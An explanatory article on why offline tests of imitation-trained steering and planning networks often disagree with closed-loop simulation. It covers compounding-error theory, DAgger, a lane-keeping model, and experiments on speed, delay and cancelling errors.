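# Offline and closed-loop simulation tests of driving networks, and why their verdicts differ

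## Two ways to test a network that steers a car

A driving network is a neural network that turns camera images or other sensor data into steering commands or a planned path for a car. Engineers test such networks in two ways. In an offline test, they run the network on a fixed set of frames, which its outputs cannot change, and compare each output with a reference. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and each output affects what the camera shows next. Offline testing is also called model-level or open-loop testing, and closed-loop testing is also called system-level or online testing.

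The two tests can give opposite results for the same network. A network may leave its lane even though its steering angles are within a degree or so of a human driver's, or it may drive well despite large errors on single frames. This matters because the offline test is much cheaper and developers run it first.

### Learning to steer by imitation

Most automated driving systems divide the work among modules. In the usual arrangement, described in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a sensing module collects data from cameras, radar and laser scanners, a perception module finds the road and obstacles in the data, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end design combines perception, planning and control in a single module built on neural networks. Much of the research that compares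 the two tests uses the simplest form of this design, which takes a frame from one front-facing camera and outputs a steering angle.

The idea dates back to at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle on public roads. The standard modern example is *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The team recorded video and the driver's steering together during about 72 hours of ordinary human driving. Each training example pairs one frame with the driver's steering command at that moment. The network outputs its own command, and training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the two. Nobody labels lane markings or road edges. Training a network to reproduce the actions of an expert driver, human or automated, is called imitation learning.

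Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the edge and coming back. After a small mistake, a network trained to imitate only those recordings would receive views unlike its training data and slowly drift off the road. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA planned for this from the start. They added frames from two side cameras, along with artificially shifted and rotated views, and gave each one a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. Researchers call the underlying problem distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training or test data and those the network encounters when it drives. More varied training data can reduce it, but a test on frames from somebody else's driving can easily fail to reveal it.

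### The offline test

Udacity, an online education company, ran a competition in 2016 for networks that predict steering angles, and its public dataset became a common basis for offline tests. The test portion holds 5,614 dashboard camera frames recorded at 20 frames per second, or a little under five minutes of driving. Each frame is labeled with the human driver's steering angle.

The procedure is short. The tester feeds the frames to the network in order, collects one predicted angle per frame, and subtracts it from the driver's angle. The difference is the prediction error for that frame. To get one number for the whole set, the tester usually takes the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the prediction error:

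$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of frames, and θᵢ and θ̂ᵢ are the reference angle and the network's angle for frame *i*. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) ran three publicly available networks from the Udacity competition on these frames. Autumn, Komanda and Chauffeur had MAEs of 0.034, 0.039 and 0.055 on a scale where 1 stands for 25°, so their angles differed from the human driver's by between 0.9° and 1.4° on average.

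Whether 1.4° is good enough depends on the threshold chosen. Ul Haq and colleagues asked what steering error would carry a car one metre from the centre of its lane. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h and a time of 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time in braking. A car travels 22.5 metres in that time, and a heading error of 2.5° would put it about a metre to one side. They therefore passed a network on a set of frames if its MAE was below 0.1, or 2.5°. All three networks pass easily on the Udacity frames by that standard.

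The calculation gives the threshold a physical meaning, but it assumes a steady error in one direction, and the MAE doesn't measure the direction or order of the errors. An MAE of 2° could come from a network that steers 2° too far left on every frame or from one that alternates between 2° too far left and 2° too far right, and a car would respond very differently to the two.

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a test output is right or wrong. This offline test uses the human driver's angle and the threshold as a rough oracle. *DeepTest* (2017) points out that a frame usually has no single correct steering angle, since a car can tolerate small variations. The Udacity driver's steering fluctuated even on straight road. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute variations below about 3° to the driver's natural behaviour, so the noise in the reference angle can be as large as the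 error that fails a network.

Consistency checks, which come in two kinds, compare outputs with each other instead of with a reference angle. A metamorphic check, used in *DeepTest*, changes a frame in a way that should not affect the steering, such as dimming the light or changing the weather, and flags the network if its angle changes by more than a set tolerance. A differential check, which *DeepXplore* (2017) applied to driving, gives the same frame to several networks and treats disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong.

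### The closed-loop test

Bojarski and colleagues built an early closed-loop simulator from recorded video. It gave the network the first frame of a recording, then used the network's steering command and a model of the vehicle's motion to calculate the car's new position. It altered the next recorded frame to show the view from that position and gave the altered frame to the network. When the simulated car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator reset its position and recorded an intervention. The team counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave a score of 90% autonomy.

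Later simulators draw the entire scene by computer. Ul Haq and colleagues used PreScan, a commercial product, and described each test scenario by 32 attributes, among them the type of road, the weather, the car's speed and the buildings alongside. Once a scenario starts, the same cycle repeats at every time step:

1. The simulator renders the view from the car's front camera.
2. The network returns a steering angle for that frame.
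3. The simulator applies the angle to its model of the vehicle and moves the car.
4. The simulator records the car's position and renders the next frame from there.

In the closed-loop test, if the network steers slightly too far left, the next frame shows the road from slightly too far left. The network's response to that frame affects the one after it, and so on for the rest of the drive. In the offline test, a bad output on frame 100 has no effect on frame 101, because a human was driving the car that recorded both frames.

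Closed-loop tests also lack the reference angles used offline. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) observe in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* that the frames depend on where the network has taken the car, so nobody can compute a prediction error for them directly. The tester judges the car's behaviour instead. For a network that only steers, the usual measure is the lane offset, the car's sideways distance from the lane centre. A lane departure is an offset above a set limit. Ul Haq and colleagues passed the network if the largest offset in each run stayed below about one metre. Their offline and closed-loop verdicts are comparable only because they had derived their offline threshold from the same distance.

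Ul Haq and colleagues expect an offline test to be sufficient for a network that only warns a human driver. Such a network does not move the car, so its mistakes cannot affect its later inputs.

### Why most testing stayed offline

Ul Haq and colleagues listed twelve earlier studies that proposed or examined tests for driving networks. Eight tested only offline, three tested only in a closed loop, and one did both.

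Convenience explains much of this. Anyone could download labelled driving data from Udacity or from Waymo, the self-driving company, but connecting a network to a simulator is what Stocco and colleagues call "a time-consuming and daunting process". Machine learning developers also test offline as a matter of routine, holding back part of the data during training and measuring the error on it afterwards. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) sets out a general workflow in which developers deploy a model once offline testing finds no more bugs. For a car, deploying after tests on recorded frames alone is a large step, so developers usually test the network in a simulator first.

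Simulation is also slow. A single scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer with a good graphics card, and all of their more than 700 scenarios took around 350 hours, or two weeks of continuous running. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that, with newer systems, closed-loop evaluation still takes hours per model in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, and that offline evaluation is orders of magnitude faster. They add that closed-loop results vary a good deal from run to run, while offline results are almost perfectly reproducible.

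Many of these newer systems do not output a steering angle. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a planned path has become the dominant output in end-to-end research, partly because engineers can check a path for collisions before the car follows it. The offline test then typically measures the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. The closed-loop test runs the system over whole routes with other traffic and commonly reports a driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for infractions. Wang and colleagues were still asking in 2026 whether the offline test predicts the closed-loop result for these systems. That question is easier to study in steering networks, because each frame yields only one number and each run can fail in only a few ways.

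### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a tester puts one network through both tests on the same scenario and reduces each result to pass or fail. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Closed-loop pass: the car stays in its lane | Closed-loop fail: the car leaves its lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline pass:** MAE below the threshold | Agreed pass | Miss |
| **Offline fail:** MAE at or above the threshold | False alarm | Agreed failure |

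A miss is a case that passes the offline test but fails the closed-loop test, and a false alarm is the reverse. Stocco and colleagues call these false negatives and false positives, respectively.

These names treat the closed-loop verdict as the correct one. That is reasonable because the goal is to prevent the car from leaving its lane, and a wrong steering angle on one frame matters only if it contributes to that. But a simulator only approximates real driving, and simulators can disagree. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) show one network leaving its lane in two simulators and staying in it in a third, on the same road.

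A miss lets a network that cannot hold its lane pass the offline test, and the network may end up in a car if nobody runs a closed-loop test. A false alarm leads developers to spend time repairing a network that already drives acceptably, or to discard it. How often each error occurs also determines how much simulation developers could skip. If misses were rare, an offline pass would be good evidence of safe lane keeping, and developers could skip many closed-loop runs. If false alarms were rare, they could reject a network that failed offline without simulating it.

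The counts depend on where the tester sets the thresholds. Halving the MAE limit from 2.5° to 1.25° moves cases from the upper row of the table to the lower one, so the number of misses cannot rise and the number of false alarms cannot fall. An extremely strict limit would eliminate misses by failing every network. It therefore also helps to know whether scenarios with larger prediction errors tend to have larger lane offsets, since this does not depend on any threshold.

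Stocco and colleagues explain that misses can occur because small errors accumulate until the car leaves its lane, and false alarms because the car as a whole can compensate for some large errors. The published evidence conflicts on how often each occurs. Ul Haq and colleagues found many misses, whereas Stocco and colleagues, who repeated the comparison with a different way of matching frames and measuring error, found few.

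## How small steering errors grow into a lane departure

A wrong steering angle on one frame hardly moves a car, but it leaves the car pointing slightly the wrong way, and the car then drifts sideways until something turns it back. Whether it leaves the lane depends on the size of the error and on how the network steers once the car is off centre. Recordings of good driving contain few off-centre frames, so they provide little evidence of how the network would steer there. A model with three equations is enough to separate the effect of the initial error from the effect of the network's later steering.

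### A model of lane keeping

Take a car on a straight road at a constant speed *v*. Let *y* be its lane offset, ψ its heading (the angle between the car and the lane) and δ the angle of its front wheels, all positive to the left. *L* is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. For small angles, the car moves like this:

$$\dot{y} = v\,\psi, \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{L}\,\delta$$

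A car that points slightly left moves left, and a car whose wheels point slightly left keeps turning left. The third equation describes the network. Near the lane centre, a straight line approximates its response:

$$\delta = b - k\,y - h\,\psi$$

The bias *b* is the angle the network outputs when the car is centred and pointing straight ahead, where the correct angle is zero. The correction *k* is how far the network steers back for each metre of offset *y*, and *h* is how far it does so for each degree of heading ψ. A real network receives an image rather than *y* and ψ, but the view of the road changes with both, so every network has some value of *k* and *h*, even if nobody trained it to steer back.

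On a frame recorded from the lane centre, *y* and ψ are zero. The network outputs *b*, and the prediction error is *b*. An offline test on such frames therefore measures the bias and nothing else. When the network drives, all three numbers matter. Combining the equations gives

$$\ddot{y} + \frac{v h}{L}\,\dot{y} + \frac{v^2 k}{L}\,y = \frac{v^2 b}{L}$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with a damper. The correction *k* acts as the spring, *h* as the damper, and the bias *b* as a constant push to one side. If *k* and *h* are both positive, the car settles where the correction balances the bias, at an offset of *b/k*. This offset doesn't depend on the speed or the wheelbase.

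### Three networks with the same offline error

This example is calculated from these equations, not measured in any study. The car travels at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and has a wheelbase of 2.7 m. It starts centred and straight, and all three networks have a 1° bias to the left. An offset above 1.5 m counts as a lane departure, which is looser than the limit of about a metre that both Bojarski and Ul Haq used.

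| Correction for offset, *k* | Correction for heading, *h* | Error on centred frames | Result when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° per metre | 0.6° per degree | 1° | Settles 0.5 m off centre |
| 0.5° per metre | 0.6° per degree | 1° | Passes 1.5 m after about 11 seconds and settles at 2 m |
| None | None | 1° | Passes 1.5 m after about 2.6 seconds and keeps going |

In a lane 3.5 m wide, the first car stays inside the lines. The second ends up with its midpoint beyond the line. For the third, the equations reduce to

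$$y = \frac{v^2 b}{2L}\,t^2 \approx 0.224\,t^2$$

with *y* in metres and *t* in seconds, so the offset reaches 1.5 m after 2.6 seconds, or 21.5 m of road. It grows with the square of time because the bias keeps adding to the heading while the heading keeps adding to the offset.

All three networks would easily pass the offline test of Ul Haq and colleagues, which fails a network only at 2.5°. This threshold is more generous than it looks because they treated 2.5° as a constant heading error and allowed 2.7 seconds for the car to drift one metre. If the front wheels are 2.5° off, the heading error grows. Without correction, this car would be one metre off centre after 1.3 seconds and about 4 m off after 2.7 seconds.

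Human drivers do not stay exactly in the centre of the lane, so real frames contain some information about *k* and *h*, but little of it shows up in the mean absolute error. Suppose the driver wanders up to 20 cm to either side and steers back at 2° per metre. The network with no correction still outputs 1° on every frame, while the driver's angle varies between 0.4° left and 0.4° right. The errors range from 0.6° to 1.4°, and if the driver spends equal time on each side, they average exactly 1°, the same as before. A frame-by-frame comparison could in principle reveal the pattern, but the driver's own fluctuations of up to 3° would make it hard to find.

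A network with zero bias can still be unsafe. Suppose *b* and *h* are zero and the network steers 0.5° away from the centre for each metre of offset. Its error on centred frames is zero, but an offset of 1 cm grows to 1.5 m in about 12 seconds, doubling every second and a half after a slower start. This exponential growth comes entirely from a response that centred frames never trigger.

Training has the same weakness as the offline test. Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024) point out in *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance* that the usual training methods shuffle the frames and penalise a weak but consistent bias very little. If a network steers 1° too far left on every frame, the loss function counts many separate small errors, but together they keep the car turning left.

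The model leaves out a great deal, including curves, tyre slip and the network's computing time. It also keeps *k* and *h* constant at every offset, which probably makes the network look better than it is. A network trained on few frames from a metre off centre may steer back firmly at 20 cm but steer arbitrarily at 1 m. Most imitation learning theory is about this problem.

### The quadratic bound

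*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains why distribution shift tends to get worse during a drive. Once a mistake has taken the car off centre, the camera images are less like the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Images from near the edge of the road are very rare in that data, so the controller is likely to make a poor decision there.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the possible damage. Consider a drive of *T* decisions, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Suppose the network picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations that the *expert* encounters. An offline test estimates exactly this quantity. If *J* is the expected total cost of a drive, then

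$$J(\text{network}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of *T* arises because the network has *T* chances to make a mistake, so the probability of at least one during the drive is at most *T*ε. The other arises because the first mistake may put the network in situations the expert never visited, and ε does not measure how often it errs there. In the worst case every remaining decision is bad, and the drive's total cost exceeds the expert's by up to *T*.

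A network that makes 20 decisions a second makes 1,200 in a minute. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions and its mistakes do not affect each other, it makes 0.12 mistakes a minute on average. The bound allows an extra cost of up to 144, and some problems come within a constant factor of that limit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. With the same error rate and 1,200 predictions, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 67 mistakes.

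Bagnell suggests reading *T* as an effective horizon, meaning how long the effects of one mistake last, which can be shorter than the whole drive. In the lane-keeping model, the car with the strong correction is within a few centimetres of its settling point after five seconds, so the effect of a single disturbance fades quickly and the effective horizon is short. The car with no correction never recovers from a disturbance.

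### DAgger

If the trouble is that the expert's drives omit the situations the network gets into, one remedy is to collect those situations and ask the expert about them. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and a first network trains on the recording.
2. The network drives. At each step the expert supplies the steering angle they would have chosen, which the system records but does not carry out.
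3. The new frames and angles join all the earlier data, and a new network trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and at the end the developer keeps the network that did best in validation.

In the model, the first recording fixes *b*, and the later ones fix *k* and *h* because they pair off-centre frames with reasonable steering back to the centre. The shifted camera views that Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA added before training supply similar information without an expert in the loop.

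The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of *T* with a number *u*:

$$J(\text{network}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

ε_N is the error of the best single network on the data from all *N* rounds, which includes situations that the learned networks got into. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to *T*. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again. For lane keeping, *u* is usually small on an open road, where a competent driver who takes over half a metre off centre is back in the centre within seconds, but not when there is a wall or an oncoming lorry at the edge of the lane.

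Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The controller set the steering five times a second as a linear function of the pixels in a 25 by 19 image, while the kart moved at a fixed speed. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 frames.

A controller trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all much alike. Bagnell reports that it fell off the track three to four times per lap on average. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15. The human-trained controller's error on held-out frames was close to its error on the training frames, according to Bagnell, so a standard offline check did not reveal the falls. The similar errors also meant that overfitting was not the problem.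 Neither was the linear controller, since the same kind of controller stayed on the track when it had better data.

The method needs a teacher to supply correct steering angles for a car the teacher is not steering, which is awkward for a person and easier for an automated planner. It is still used for much larger systems. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery behaviour as still scarce in training data and describes two recent systems, CRAFT and PaIR-Drive, that, like DAgger, apply a teacher's guidance to the network's own drives.

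### When longer drives cost nothing extra

For more than a decade the usual reading of these results was that plain imitation suffers a quadratic penalty and interactive methods like DAgger avoid it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is partly an artefact of the analysis. (Behaviour cloning is another name for plain imitation, with no further help from the expert.)

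The older argument bounds the chance of a mistake on one step and multiplies it by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the network departs from the expert *anywhere* in a drive. They train with the log loss, which rewards the network for giving high probability to the expert's actions. Added up over a whole drive, this amounts to fitting the probability of the complete drive, and *n* recorded drives then determine that probability to within an error of order 1/*n*, however long each drive is. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ here is a small failure probability and not a steering angle, the network falls short of the expert by at most

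$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

*R* is the largest total reward a drive can earn, and |Π| is the number of different policies the network could represent. The formula does not include the length of the drive. If every step can earn up to 1, *R* and the shortfall both grow with length, but linearly, not quadratically. Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can do better in general under these assumptions. In experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the imitators' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

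The result holds only under several conditions, and steering meets only some of them. The network must use the same weights at every time step, as any ordinary driving network does. The total reward must be bounded, which is true if the tester only marks each drive as passed or failed. The network must also be able to represent the expert's policy, which is doubtful when it gets one frame and the human driver has a memory, mirrors and a destination. The version above also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and the Udacity driver did not. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, under which the quadratic dependence can return.

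The largest obstacle is that steering angles are continuous, while both the quadratic bound and the result of Foster and colleagues depend on learning to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That requirement makes sense for a button press, but a network that outputs 3.1° when the driver chose 3.2° has made a mistake by this standard, and it will make one on practically every frame. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows formally that a learner with *n* examples can approximate a smooth function to within an error of about 1/*n* and still have essentially no chance of matching its exact value at a new point. For a steering network, ε in the old bound is therefore close to 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. Rounding the angles into bins makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces a rounding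 error that can also compound.

### What expert data leave open

With continuous actions, error can grow faster than quadratically in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed control problems in which the error during execution is exponentially larger than the error on the expert's data, even though the expert's behaviour is smooth and predictable and disturbances die away both with the expert in control and with no control at all. Their lower bound grows as 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, a factor of about 130 after 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. The result applies to every method that learns only from expert data and produces a smooth policy based on the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise.

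Their argument can be simplified to one dimension. Suppose a deviation *x* changes at each step to either ρ*x* + *u* or −ρ*x* + *u*, where ρ is greater than 1, *u* is the control action, and the learner is not told which of the two systems it is controlling. For small deviations, a smooth policy sets *u* to some multiple of *x*. Any multiple makes the deviation grow in at least one of the two systems. The expert knows the system and keeps *x* at zero, so the recordings contain no deviations and cannot show which multiple is right. The multiple plays the same role as *k* in the lane-keeping model, where expert drives that stay on the centre line are equally consistent with a network that steers back towards the line and one that steers away from it.

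Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on one of their constructed systems. As training went on, the error on held-out expert data fell while the error in execution rose. A developer who chose the saved version with the lowest offline error would have picked one that performed poorly in execution.

The first result does not apply directly to a car, because it assumes that disturbances die away without any control, and a car with its steering fixed never returns to its lane. For systems without that property, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger result, in which the error can double at every step whatever the learning method. Both results, however, describe the worst problem in a family. In the lane-keeping model, an uncorrected bias produces quadratic growth, and exponential growth requires a network that steers the wrong way. Engineers also know how steering affects a car's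 direction, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knows the system can avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise it. Ordinary imitation training imposes no such restriction, so the theory supports the modest conclusion that low error on expert frames does not by itself guarantee a correction in the right direction.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors compound only mildly under plain imitation, without any interaction, if the expert recovers from disturbances and the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. Human drivers recover and wander a little, so both conditions hold to some degree. But the more tightly the recorded drivers keep to one line, the smaller the training error must be before this guarantee applies.

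Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned the idea into a procedure. While the expert controls the system, the recorder adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions before they take effect, but stores the actions the expert intended. Some drives must stay undisturbed, because disturbances shift the average path. For a car, this would mean jolting the wheels slightly and recording how the driver responds, which is direct evidence about *k* and *h*. The data is collected once, without the repeated rounds of DAgger, and they proved that this prevents errors from compounding exponentially when the expert and the system are smooth and the expert can recover. On a standard simulated running robot, the procedure did about as well as the interactive methods.

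Their other remedy, action chunking, has the network output a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before the next observation. This works only if the system is stable between observations. A network that outputs wheel angles does not meet this condition. One that outputs a planned path may come closer if a separate controller keeps the car on the path, because that controller stabilizes the car's position much as Zhang and colleagues describe for robot arms.

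### Speed and delay

The explanation so far leaves out the delay between the camera capturing a frame and the wheels responding. The car keeps moving during that delay. Tampuu and colleagues studied this with Donkey Cars, one-tenth-scale model cars with a front camera and an onboard Raspberry Pi computer. The cars drove on a walled track 17 m long and 60 to 80 cm wide, and the networks controlled only the steering.

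The first experiment varied the speed. Tampuu and colleagues had a competent network drive the car to collect two datasets of about 20,000 frames each, one at 0.7 m/s and one at 1.1 m/s. A person with a gamepad steers less precisely at higher speed, which would have confounded the comparison. They trained separate networks on the slow and the fast data, some with a single frame as input and some with three consecutive frames. They then measured the mean absolute error on recordings and counted collisions with the walls over ten laps, both at each speed.

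| Network | Speed in the test | Mean absolute error | Collisions in 10 laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame, trained slow | Slow | 0.0232 | 0 |
| | Fast | 0.0473 | 10 |
| Single frame, trained fast | Fast | 0.0237 | 2 |
| | Slow | 0.0266 | 16 |
| Three frames, trained slow | Slow | 0.0888 | 0 |
| | Fast | 0.1298 | 20 |
| Three frames, trained fast | Fast | 0.0612 | 8 |
| | Slow | 0.0614 | 19 |

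Every network drove worse at the speed it had not trained on. Offline error also rose for the networks trained on slow data, but it hardly changed for those trained on fast data. When the single-frame network trained on fast data was tested on slow driving, which is supposed to be easier, its error rose only from 0.0237 to 0.0266, while its collisions rose from 2 to 16. The three-frame network trained on slow data had more than three times the fast-trained network's error on the same slow recordings, but it had no collisions.

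At higher speed, a car travels farther before it responds to steering, so the driver must start to turn earlier. Two metres before a bend, the camera image is nearly the same at low and high speed, but the correct steering angle differs. Networks trained on fast driving therefore turned too early at low speed and hit the inside wall, while those trained on slow driving turned too late at high speed and hit the outside wall. Much of this did not show up in the offline error, by coincidence. All the networks tended to steer less sharply than the teacher, and slow driving needs gentler steering, so the two discrepancies partly cancelled in the average.

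The numbers are small and come from one track, and the networks were retrained on all the data between the offline measurement and the driving test. The pattern is still consistent across four networks. A developer who tested only on held-out frames from the training speed would have had no warning, and a single frame contains almost no information about speed that the network could use to adjust.

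The second experiment varied the delay. A skilled human drove laps averaging 8.32 seconds, or about 2 m/s. The network needed 24 milliseconds to compute a steering angle, and Tampuu and colleagues made the car wait up to 100 milliseconds longer before acting on it. As a countermeasure, they also tried pairing each frame with the driver's steering 50, 100 or 150 milliseconds later, rather than at that moment, so that the network learned to output the angle that would be right by the time it took effect. For each combination, they raised the speed until the car began to crash regularly, backed off slightly, and recorded the average lap time.

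| Delay | Steering from the same moment | 50 ms later | 100 ms later | 150 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 8.5 s | 7.4 s | No clean lap | No clean lap |
| 49 ms | 8.6 s | 7.8 s | 8.0 s | No clean lap |
| 74 ms | 10.1 s | 9.1 s | 8.5 s | No clean lap |
| 99 ms | 11.5 s | 10.5 s | 9.4 s | 8.1 s |
| 124 ms | 12.5 s | 11.3 s | 10.6 s | 9.1 s |

The ordinary network matched the human's pace with delays of 24 and 49 milliseconds but not with 74. The network trained on steering from 100 milliseconds later is more surprising. It could not complete a clean lap at any speed with the shortest delay, and with 25 milliseconds *more* delay it lapped faster than the human. It was the same network throughout, with the same output for every frame, so its offline error was identical in both cases. No choice of threshold could make an offline test distinguish them. (Longer delays also meant fewer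 decisions per second, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of delay alone.)

Tampuu and colleagues argue that delay should be judged by the distance the car covers before it reacts, which is delay multiplied by speed. For a delay of 50 milliseconds, that distance is 10 cm at 2 m/s, a sizeable part of a track 60 cm wide, and 1.4 m at 100 km/h. The lane-keeping model supports this, because when progress along the road is measured in metres instead of seconds, speed disappears from its equations and the delay appears only as this distance. In the example with the strong correction (*k* of 2° per metre, *h* of 0.6), the car swings from side to side more and more widely if it travels more than about 5.8 m before reacting. That distance corresponds to a delay of 0.7 seconds at 30 km/h but only 0.2 seconds at 100 km/h.

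An offline test captures the effects of neither computation delay nor driving speed. The network can take any amount of time to process each frame, and the human driver had already set the car's speed when the frames were recorded. A closed-loop test can include both factors, but only if the tester sets it up that way. Pausing the simulator while the network computes removes the delay, and driving at half the usual speed changes the task. Tampuu and colleagues had earlier tested steering networks on a full-size car at 0.5 to 0.8 times the human driver's speed, for safety. Their later results suggest that such slow trials can make a good network look bad.

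## When large errors on single frames do no harm

A network can also fail the offline test and still drive well. The mean absolute error counts every error at its full size, but a car's path depends on the accumulated effect of many steering angles, so errors in opposite directions can offset each other. Steering hardware, a tracker or a planner may also process the network's output and remove errors before they affect the car's path. Sometimes an angle counts as an error only because the human driver chose a different safe one.

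### Errors that cancel

The model car from the lane-keeping example drives at 30 km/h on a straight road, with a network that never corrects for drift. The network alternates between steering 3° too far left on one frame and 3° too far right on the next. Its MAE is 3°, so it fails the 2.5° threshold of Ul Haq and colleagues.

At 20 frames per second, each angle lasts 0.05 seconds. A wheel angle of 3° turns this car at about 9.3° per second, so the first frame turns it 0.46° to the left and the second turns it straight again. The heading swings between 0° and 0.46° and averages 0.23°. At 8.33 m/s, that is a sideways drift of 3.4 cm per second, and the car needs half a minute to get one metre off centre. Errors that keep the same sign for longer do far more damage:

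| The 3° error changes sides | MAE | Average drift | Time until 1 m off centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 3° | 3.4 cm/s | About 30 seconds |
| Every 5 frames | 3° | 17 cm/s | About 6 seconds |
| Every 20 frames | 3° | 67 cm/s | 1.3 seconds |
| Never | 3° | Keeps growing | 1.2 seconds |

Errors that switch sign on every frame are an extreme case. Consecutive frames look almost alike, so a real network's errors on them tend to have the same sign. How much the errors cancel therefore depends on how long they keep the same sign.

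The offline verdict has some merit, because a car whose front wheels jerk through 6° twenty times a second would be miserable to ride in. It counts as a false alarm only because the closed-loop test measures nothing but lane offset.

### Smoothing and correction

Steering hardware weakens fast errors. A steering motor with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, for example, would turn the wheels only about 0.7° to either side in the alternating case. Many systems also limit how quickly the steering angle can change. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, simulated a lane-centring system that sends 100 steering messages a second, and they capped the change of angle at 0.25°, which they give as the limit in production systems. If that cap applies to each message, a 10° error on a single frame turns the model car by 0.2° instead of 1.5°. The cap also delays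 sharp turns that are needed. Neither the motor nor the cap reduces a constant bias.

Steering on later frames can correct much of the drift caused by errors on single frames. Suppose the network's steering is off by 3° on every frame, to the left or right at random. Without correction, the model car is typically about 0.9 m off centre after three seconds, and the offset keeps growing. If the network also steers back by 2° per metre of offset and 0.6° per degree of heading error, the typical offset levels off at about 17 cm. In both cases, the network's error is 3° on frames where the car is centred.

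Even a constant 3° steering bias can be tolerable if the network corrects strongly enough. If it steers back by 4° for every metre the car is off centre, the car settles 75 cm off centre, within a one-metre limit.

### More than one safe action

Suppose a van is parked ahead, there is room on both sides, and the human driver passed 1.5 m to the left of its centre. A network that plans to pass 1.5 m to the right has an error of 3 m at that point, while one that plans to drive straight into the van has an error of 1.5 m. An offline test that measures distance from the driver's path therefore gives the plan that crashes a better score than the plan that passes on the right.

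Recent planning networks show a milder version of this. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes how two end-to-end networks, UniAD and SparseDrive, were trained further on generated dangerous scenes, each with a single reference path. At three seconds ahead, SparseDrive's distance from the reference grew from 1.97 m to 2.39 m, while its rate of planned collisions fell from 10.8% to 7.7%. UniAD's distance fell from 16.77 m to 1.99 m, and its rate of planned collisions fell from 9.6% to 3.6%. Although UniAD's plans were now much closer to the reference, its collision rate in a closed-loop crash test only fell from 66.7% to 65.2%.

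A driver steering along an empty lane has less choice, but can still return to the centre quickly or slowly. A test that accepted any safe steering angle would need a way to determine which angles are safe, and whether an angle is safe depends on what the network does next.

### Errors that a planner ignores

In a modular system, the perception network outputs lane lines or boxes around other road users, and the offline test compares these outputs with reference annotations. Many output errors have no effect on the car's driving, because the planner would have produced the same plan without them.

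Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, counted how often a change in detections makes a driving decision better or worse. They ran one object detector at low and high image resolution and passed both sets of detections to a simple braking controller. The controller considers only objects within a corridor 2.4 m wide and has three commands: keep speed, slow down and brake hard. Its loss penalises braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands. The higher resolution changed the loss on 273 (8%) of 3,376 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. A car-following planner called IDM was even less sensitive. Its safety loss changed in 5 of 1,440 recorded traffic situations.

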